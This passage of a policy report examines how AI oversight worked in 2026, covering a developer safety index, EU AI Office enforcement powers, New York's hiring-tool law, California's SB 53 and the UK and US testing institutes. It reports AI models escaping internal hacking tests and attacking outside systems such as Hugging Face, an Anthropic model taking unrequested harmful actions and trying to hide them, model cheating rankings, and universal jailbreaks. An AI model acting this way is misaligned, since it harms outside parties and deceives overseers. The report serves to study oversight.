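The tracker also has a conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI's model came first on cheating. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The tests are more objective than a panel's opinion, but someone with no ties to a developer should repeat them.

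### The break-ins of 2026

The index's evidence ended in early June, so its grades can be tested against the most serious known incidents, which came to light over the summer. By a simple count, the grades seem to have predicted poorly, because the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three incidents involved the two developers with the highest grades and the most elaborate oversight. Meta's models have also got into outside systems, and OpenAI's spokesperson has said that every major laboratory has found this problem, which would include Google.

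Incident counts don't show that oversight bodies make things worse, because a developer that hardly tests its models for hacking has few chances to see one escape from a test. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for risk assessment because reviewers found little or nothing to assess. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 hacking tests and has three escapes, while another runs 500 and has one. The first has three times as many escapes, but its rate per test is 0.03%, compared with 0.2% for the second. Developers don't publish the number of tests they run, so outsiders can't calculate this rate.

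A developer's safety record also depends on how capable its models are. A weak model may try to escape and fail, so its developer's record stays clean because of the model's limits rather than the developer's precautions. As its models improve, that developer could suddenly start having incidents without having become more careless.

Since the number of disclosed incidents also depends on how hard a company looks, the best available clue is who found each problem first:

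- OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced it, which is a failure of detection as well as of control.
- Anthropic disclosed its own three incidents on 30 July, about ten days after OpenAI made the connection. This counts in its favour on disclosure, but it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic noticed each break-in. The timing also suggests that OpenAI's case may have prompted Anthropic to search its records, in which case a developer that never searched would still look clean.
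- Alibaba Cloud had an incident in which a model acted without permission. Reviewers for the 2026 index thought the company had dealt with it properly, although it has no special oversight body.

On this evidence, Anthropic handled disclosure better than OpenAI. Nobody can yet rank developers by how well they control their models, because that would take the number of tests, the date of each failure and the date somebody noticed it. A regulator could require developers to report all three without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

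### Other explanations for the pattern

If developers with special governance bodies are somewhat safer, their founders' beliefs may be the reason. Founders who fear AI may both set up a trust and spend more on testing, as with cautious banks. But founders' public statements are a poor guide to these beliefs. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, a proposed California safety law, yet his company xAI has some of the worst grades. Reviewers saw a similar gap between the safety messages of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and Google's political behaviour.

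Staff can put pressure on a company without any formal body. Google DeepMind's employees have objected to its military contracts, and developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety. Customers can also put pressure on a company. A bank that buys an AI model to handle its documents will want one that attackers can't easily take over, so a developer has a commercial reason to fix that weakness whatever its board thinks. Customers have much less reason to care about dangers to other people.

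Scale and business model may explain even more. Testing for rare dangers takes specialists and computing power, which large companies can afford more easily. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify, so it can't monitor or withdraw them as Anthropic can. The article describes three other developers in the index as makers of open models, and they and Mistral are all in the bottom five. Whether a developer's models are open or closed therefore separates high scores from low ones about as well as formal governance does.

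Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its size and business model usually change slowly. Meta rose from a D in the winter 2025 edition of the index to a D+ in summer 2026 without creating a special oversight body, and reviewers noticed that its attitude to risk had shifted after a change of leadership. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C over the same period, although the institute recorded no change in its structure. Different evidence or a new reviewer could explain such small changes in a subjective grade, but they suggest that leaders can change a developer's behaviour while its formal structure stays the same.

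## How have AI regulators used the powers the law gives them?

So far, AI regulators have asked many questions and imposed few penalties. The EU AI Office sent formal questions to about 30 companies within a month of getting its enforcement powers, but it is not known to have fined anyone. New York City's inspectors found one violation of the city's law on automated hiring tools in a group of companies, and state auditors later found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. Critics say a model release broke California's AI safety law, SB 53, but the state's attorney general has not publicly enforced the law in that case.

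### What the AI Office can do

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A national regulator therefore can't step in if the AI Office does nothing.

Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had five main powers to enforce these duties:

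1. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying.
2. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint outside experts to do so.
3. It can require a developer to reduce a risk or correct a breach.
4. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.
5. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

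The 3% limit is the higher one for any developer with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million.

The detailed rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on 10 August. They let the Commission request access for evaluators to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. It can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the developer cannot find out which weaknesses they are looking for.

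In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if initial evidence suggests a breach. These measures explicitly include keeping a model off the market. It is less clear whether the Commission could stop an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to sell one of the models.

Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and normally give the developer's outside advisers access to the file. The absence of a fine in the first few months is therefore only weak evidence that the AI Office is reluctant to impose one.

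### How independent it is on paper

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Commission makes formal decisions, such as imposing fines. The table applies the five dimensions of Gilardi's index of formal independence to the Office. The scores are rough and illustrative because the index was not designed for a department of the Commission.

| Dimension | The AI Office | Rough score |
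|---|---|---|
| Head | The AI Act sets no term, appointment procedure or protection from dismissal | 0 |
| Management board | None | 0 |
| Government and parliament | It belongs to the executive, and the AI Act does not declare it independent | 0 |
| Money and organisation | It depends on the EU budget, and the Commission decides its structure and staffing | 0 |
| Competencies | Only it enforces the rules on general-purpose models | 1 |

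The AI Office's average independence score is 0.20, compared with 0.41 for Gilardi's 106 regulators. The entire score comes from the office's exclusive powers, which Hanretty and Koop would not count as independence. The office is arguably closer to a ministry, which would score 0, than to an agency.

EU treaties require commissioners to act independently of national governments, so a low score doesn't mean that those governments can give the AI Office orders. Interference is more likely to come from the Commission itself, which has other goals besides containing AI risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, also wants Europe to have its own advanced models. In an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she called speeding up their development the most important thing for European independence in AI. An enforcement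 decision that slowed a European developer would conflict with that goal.

The Commission also negotiates trade for the EU, so it has to consider whether a fine on an American developer could lead to new tariffs. But belonging to a powerful institution also has advantages. According to Soares, the Commission announced its €890 million fine on Google despite the Trump administration's growing criticism of the EU's digital rules. A small independent agency might have found it harder to announce such a fine under that pressure.

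The AI Office has better formal protection from developers' influence when it hires outside evaluators. The Commission must check whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months. These rules are useful because few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of those people have worked for the companies that make the models.

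### How many people it has

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen had said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The small differences probably reflect different dates or ways of counting.

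The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, which would raise the total by about a quarter, to 183. The new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so they could not help with the first months of enforcement.

Whether the present staff is large enough depends on what the AI Office tries to do. If it concentrates on about ten developers of the most advanced models, it has nearly four safety specialists for each. That could be enough to read a developer's test reports and question its engineers, but probably not to repeat the tests, investigate a serious incident and keep up with several new models a year. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates developers' safety frameworks, told Soares that, for this reason, the AI Office should concentrate on the most capable models.

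The office has some outside help. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become its lead scientific adviser and will help it test models, although his job also covers innovation and AI adoption. The panel of 60 independent experts can give advice and can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if the panel needs it for its own work.

### The first formal questions

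The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent requests for information to AI companies, but published accounts disagree on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU and who is therefore well placed to know, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late for at least the first requests, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them.

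The later date probably comes from Virkkunen's announcement. 29 August was a Saturday, and according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), she posted on LinkedIn that weekend about enforcing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September.

The August requests to model developers were binding, because the AI Act's rule for models has no voluntary version. The European Commission's *Article 91* says a developer "shall supply the information requested". According to Mondaq, ignoring a request can lead to the maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. There is still some confusion about whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that under another part of the Act, which covers AI systems such as chatbots, a company may ignore a simple request and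 risks a fine only if it answers and gets something wrong.

Virkkunen said in October that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten developers of the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the companies asked.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an article by the news site Euractiv, lists what the safety questions covered:

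- how developers protect their models and computers from attack
- how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model
- what access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

These questions are sensible, but they don't directly cover the most serious known incident, which happened at OpenAI that summer. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test before release, and nobody stole them. The letters are not public and may ask about such escapes, since protection against AI systems could include them. If they don't, the AI Office asked mainly about threats from outside the laboratory just after an incident that began inside one.

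A regulator's request for information can change a developer's behaviour before the developer answers, because having to describe its evaluations gives the developer a good reason to arrange better ones. The Commission also sent guidance with its questions on how outside evaluations should work. Outsiders can't yet tell whether developers arranged better evaluations as a result, because neither the answers nor the Commission's assessment of them is public.

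### How the AI Office could learn of a failure

Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, so in principle it should have heard about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI. When journalists asked about the summer's incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said only that the Commission took them very seriously and was in close contact with the companies. It is therefore unknown whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack before the news became public, or how much detail it gave.

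The office has other sources of information. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) says they must identify themselves and explain the alleged breach. A business that depends on a model may not want to put its name to a complaint against its supplier, and it would rarely know about a failure in the developer's own tests. The developer's employees would know, and they can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. For an incident like OpenAI's, that tool is probably the most valuable of the new channels, but it works only if employees have heard of it and trust it.

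### The case for dialogue and the case for penalties

In the year before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, its AI Office discussed developers' safety work with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its enforcement powers where the dialogues aren't sufficient.

There are good reasons for this approach. The rules are new, and neither regulators nor companies know exactly what counts as adequate protection against a rare disaster. Engineers will probably explain a weakness more openly if they don't expect a fine for admitting it. Conversations can also get a problem fixed before a model is released, whereas a fine comes months afterwards. And a few dozen officials have time for many more conversations than formal investigations.

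The Commission seems to have rewarded companies that cooperated, which gives companies a reason to talk to it if they want to avoid formal demands. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers had not received the August questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues.

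Critics worry that dialogue will replace enforcement. Before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups asked it to use them "with confidence and resolve", and argued that the rules would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also argues that early choices will affect how seriously developers take the voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act.

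The critics can point to OpenAI. The company had signed the code, and the year of cooperative supervision still didn't prevent its models from attacking Hugging Face. Fines might not have prevented the attack either, since OpenAI didn't intend it and already had strong reasons to avoid it. But a credible threat of a fine might have made the company less willing to restart its hacking tests so soon after the warning signs of early July.

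Dialogue is also hard for outsiders to evaluate. The public record can look the same whether the AI Office persuades a developer to delay a dangerous model or fails to notice the danger. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack as "silence". The AI Office could answer this criticism without revealing secrets by publishing how many dialogues it has held, how many problems it has raised and how many of those problems developers have fixed.

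By early December 2026, the AI Office doesn't seem to have taken any public step stronger than the August requests, such as an evaluation, corrective order or fine under its new powers. In October, Virkkunen said that a company that considers its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, but she didn't announce an order to that effect. Mätzler's article of 2 December still discusses the August requests.

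The AI Office's small staff limits what it can do but doesn't fully explain this record, because 38 safety specialists could evaluate one model or open one case. Its willingness to act is still mostly untested. By Touzet's reckoning, it has little time left to set a firmer tone, since three to six months from 2 August is early November 2026 to early February 2027. A fairer test might be what it does after reading the answers to its questions. If the answers show serious gaps and the AI Office doesn't act within a year, reluctance will be the most likely explanation.

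### New York City's law on hiring tools

The AI Act also has rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants. Help Net Security reports that the EU has postponed those rules until 2 December 2027. New York City has regulated such software for much longer, and auditors have checked how well the city enforces its law.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated employment decision tools, which score or rank applicants and play a large part in deciding who gets hired or promoted. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for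 later ones, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation.

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.80. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can legally use a tool with a very low ratio as long as it publishes the result. The law relies on publicity to discourage biased tools, so it can't work if employers don't publish.

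For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from only 13 (3.3%).

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools, and others have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The city's rules make that decision fairly easy, because they cover a tool only if its score outweighs every other factor or can override human judgement. An employer that says a manager makes the final decision can conclude that it has nothing to publish. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell this employer from one that is breaking the law, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

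A regulator should be able to tell the difference, because it can ask the employer. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors found at least 17 instances of potential noncompliance at the same companies.

The auditors didn't prove the 17 potential violations, but even if only six were real, the department found at most one of those six.

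The department also relied heavily on complaints, and it received only two about these tools in about two years. One reason is that rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software made the decision. Some employers fail to provide the required notice about the tool, so the worst offenders are the least likely to attract complaints. People who did want to complain could also have trouble reaching the department. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline did not get through to the right place.

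New York's main problem is therefore detecting violations. The department could fine employers, but only for violations it found. Its limited technical expertise probably contributed, because deciding whether the law covers a tool requires understanding how the tool works. The audit is weaker evidence of whether officials were willing to punish employers, since they had so few cases to decide.

Poor detection also weakens the penalty. Suppose an employer has a one-in-six chance of being caught and expects a single $500 fine. The expected cost of breaking the law is about $83, probably far less than the price of an audit. Daily fines could make the cost much higher, but only after somebody notices the violation. An employer may also avoid publishing a low impact ratio for fear of a discrimination lawsuit.

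The Comptroller's method would work well for larger regulators. Checking 32 companies a second time takes little work and shows how much the regulator missed, without waiting for anyone to suffer serious harm. Independent experts could do the same for the AI Office by re-examining its assessment of two or three developers each year.

### California's SB 53 and GPT-5.3-Codex

In California's first well-known dispute over SB 53, the evidence was in OpenAI's own published documents, so detection was not the problem. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so a ruling that the company had broken its promises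 might hurt it more than the fine.

The dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. The House members also raised its release in their letter to Altman. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "high" hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing it without the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required to keep a model from acting against its developer's wishes.

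OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-term autonomy, which it said this one lacked.

The dispute depends on what the framework promised and on what the model could do. A court could settle the first question by reading the text, but the second is harder because OpenAI lacked robust tests for autonomy. OpenAI was also inconsistent in treating the model as a high hacking risk without waiting for proof, but not doing the same for autonomy. This makes the watchdog's reading the more natural one for a safety document, although it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

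The case also shows a weakness in SB 53. The law mostly holds developers to their own promises, so a developer takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one, whose meaning it can dispute. Developers can also change which promises the law covers. Three months after the release, OpenAI published the narrower framework that it now uses to comply with SB 53. There is no evidence that it did so because of the dispute, but other developers could see the advantage of promising less.

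Rob Bonta, the attorney general, has not publicly brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. He may have investigated confidentially, or concluded that OpenAI's reading was defensible. It is less likely that he is generally reluctant to confront the company, because he sued it in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, although under much older laws than SB 53.

California has shown that it has the lawyers and the will to act after a serious incident, but not yet that it will enforce a safety promise before anyone gets hurt, which was the main reason for making such promises enforceable. Bonta could make progress without winning a penalty by publicly explaining how he interprets the duty to follow a framework. Developers would then know whether they can rely on ambiguous wording that they wrote themselves.

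## What have government bodies achieved without powers written for AI?

The British and American institutes that test AI models can't fine a developer or stop a release, but they have examined many leading models before the public could use them. In June 2026 the US government used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and only asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. Both companies complied quickly. It is much less clear whether any of this lowered risk. The British institute also soon learned that a decision in Washington could cut off its access to new models.

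### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would study dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave aside bias and freedom of speech.

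Britain has no law written for advanced AI, so the UK AI Security Institute gets models through voluntary agreements with developers. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, its researchers remove many of the restrictions in a public version, give the model long tasks such as finding software flaws, and report the results to the developer.

The British institute is well funded for this work. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its American counterpart's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

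In 2026 the institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its June launch. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee. By October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In one test that summer, an Anthropic model took harmful actions nobody had asked for and tried to hide them. The researchers stopped it after about an hour.

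It is harder to say what developers changed as a result. Eastern Eye says the findings help them strengthen their safeguards, but gives no example of a changed safeguard. A December 2025 report from the institute, covering two years of testing, provides some indirect evidence. The institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, although they could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way.

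We would expect this improvement if developers were fixing the flaws the institute found. But developers also employ their own testers and have customers who want secure products, so safeguards might have improved about as much without the institute. The institute could help settle this by publishing, some months after each release, how many serious flaws it reported, how many of those the developer already knew about, and how many the developer fixed before launch.

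### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, and its job is to be the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

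CAISI has been much less stable than its British counterpart. The Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of CAISI's parent institute was still running it as acting director. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

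CAISI had also stopped publishing its findings about the safety of particular models, and in August Congress began asking why. A developer that receives an unpublished finding can still fix the flaw, so its work may still be useful. But customers and other researchers can't learn from the findings, and nobody outside can tell whether a developer ignored a warning.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Political support might give CAISI more testers but also make it harder for them to publish negative findings about a favoured company.

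President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive the model. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency will run classified tests as part of the system.

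The order can't force a developer to take part. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance approval for a model. Within four weeks, however, the administration was deciding who could use two companies' newest models.

### The export ban on Anthropic's models

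Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

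The legal basis was US export law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technology that leave the country. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect at once. The department has often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was its first known use of export controls on a particular AI model.

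Lawyers disagreed about whether the law authorized the ban. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic objection that a person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has exported any technology to that person. The essay calls the ban's legal basis novel and uncertain.

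The government had a plausible argument. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the rules define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks, so some of a model's answers might count as technology. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law might not cover such access. One company challenged the ban in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the ban a week later.

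The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the technique could help someone make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It complied, but objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new models from every leading developer.

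Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests from programmers. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

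This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer changing a safeguard because of a government, but the change may not have made anyone much safer. Anthropic found that less capable models, including ones already on the market, could produce the same code to exploit a flaw. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's experts didn't think the original safeguards were weak. CAISI had stopped publishing its findings, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account. The promises about future models may be more valuable than the filter.

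### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June, while Fable was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few trusted partners first. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came from talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

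In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request, and cited no law that required it to. The company objected to making such a process permanent because the process keeps useful tools from the people who defend computer systems. According to Quartz (2026), about 20 partners had access while CAISI evaluated the model. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started.

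The request wasn't legally binding, but OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. Less than two weeks earlier, the same government had forced a competitor to switch off its best models. By Sacks's account, this happened after the competitor refused a request. A government without a licensing law can still have a lot of influence if it is willing to stretch another law.

The review may have improved the model. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, but he didn't say what the concerns were. The review didn't prevent that summer's worst known incident, the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model led to the attack two days after the broad release began.

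The government's review covered what customers might do with the model, but the harm came from OpenAI's own testing. Two of the warning signs described earlier, on 27 June and 4–5 July, appeared during that review. It isn't clear whether OpenAI told CAISI about either. If it did, officials approved the release anyway. If it didn't, CAISI didn't hear about the most important problem, even though its experts were working on the model and in regular contact with OpenAI's engineers.

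### How the UK lost and regained access

In August, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every leading Western model, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access.

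Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. The White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with Britain until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models again. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American policy, which Narayan had lobbied for. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

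The institute's staff and budget had not changed, and there is no sign that its work had got worse. But it had no legal right to access the models, and the American government had more influence over the developers than Britain did. Even a developer that wants to keep a voluntary agreement may come under pressure from its own government to break it.

American oversight also depends on politics. The export ban came after a separate dispute in which the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein writes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the ban, and that the government reportedly had no plans to treat other models with similar hacking abilities the same way. The concern about cybersecurity may have been sincere, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the ban was a safety decision or a punishment.

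The government also risks becoming too friendly with OpenAI. When GPT-5.6 went on general release, Altman confirmed that the company was in talks with the administration about a possible government stake. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit from the releases it was reviewing.

### Would developers have done it anyway?

A voluntary arrangement can look successful because developers agree only to things they already wanted to do. For example, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it attributed the limited preview to the government's request, but also said it chose a phased release because it was uncertain about the model's abilities. Anthropic had earlier limited the release of Mythos Preview, and no government is known to have made it do so.

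| What happened in 2026 | Legal authority | Did the companies comply? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tests before release | None, only voluntary agreements | Yes, with gaps in September | Partly, since developers also test their own models |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export law, a doubtful fit | Yes, within hours | No |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None cited | Yes | Possibly in a milder form |
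| Withholding of new models from the UK | None cited | Reportedly | Probably not |

OpenAI and Anthropic both complained publicly about what the government wanted, so they probably would not have gone as far on their own. Nobody complained about CAISI's testing agreements, which may mean that the agreements are well designed or that they include little that developers would object to.

Government influence was clearest where officials restricted access to models, but that was not where they reduced risk the most. Withholding models from British testers changed what the companies did, but it probably made oversight worse.

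### The case for voluntary access

Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that it has given governments expertise and speed that regulators lack. OpenAI agreed to work with both institutes in 2024, two years before the EU AI Office could demand access to a model. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and some tests can take place in classified settings. Companies may also be more open when they don't expect a fine, as in the AI Office's dialogues.

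Testing also helps developers. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said good tests show whether the company's systems work as intended and help it stay ahead of misuse, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. When Microsoft signed its agreement with CAISI, it also signed a similar one with the British institute.

Government bodies without powers written for AI can also act faster than those with them. GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to a government-approved release in 13 days. The European Commission must give a developer longer than that just to reply before it can impose a fine, although it can act faster in an emergency.

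Even so, the speed of events in June 2026 is a weak argument for voluntary agreements. Through the agreements, the government had experts who knew the models, but Anthropic withdrew its models because of a legal order, and OpenAI made its decision while that order was in force. The government also doesn't seem to have used its experts well. It helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, then banned the model because of a report by another company's researchers.

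Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test whether an agent acts safely. For example, a tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Narayan has said that Britain could pass binding rules if voluntary arrangements stop protecting the public. That threat may give developers another reason to cooperate, but a British law would solve only part of the problem that appeared in September. Parliament could require developers to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain. It couldn't make the White House agree, and a developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might delay its British launch.

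## Does changing the design of oversight improve its results?

Changing the design of oversight can improve results a lot if it changes the overseers' incentives. When plants in the Indian state of Gujarat no longer chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and other inspectors re-checked the auditors' work, the auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants then polluted less. The outside checks that AI developers accepted in 2026 mostly lack these features, since the developers still choose their evaluators.

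### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for some industrial plants, chosen at random, and not for others. Random selection avoids the main problem with the studies of company boards, which is that companies choose their own boards.

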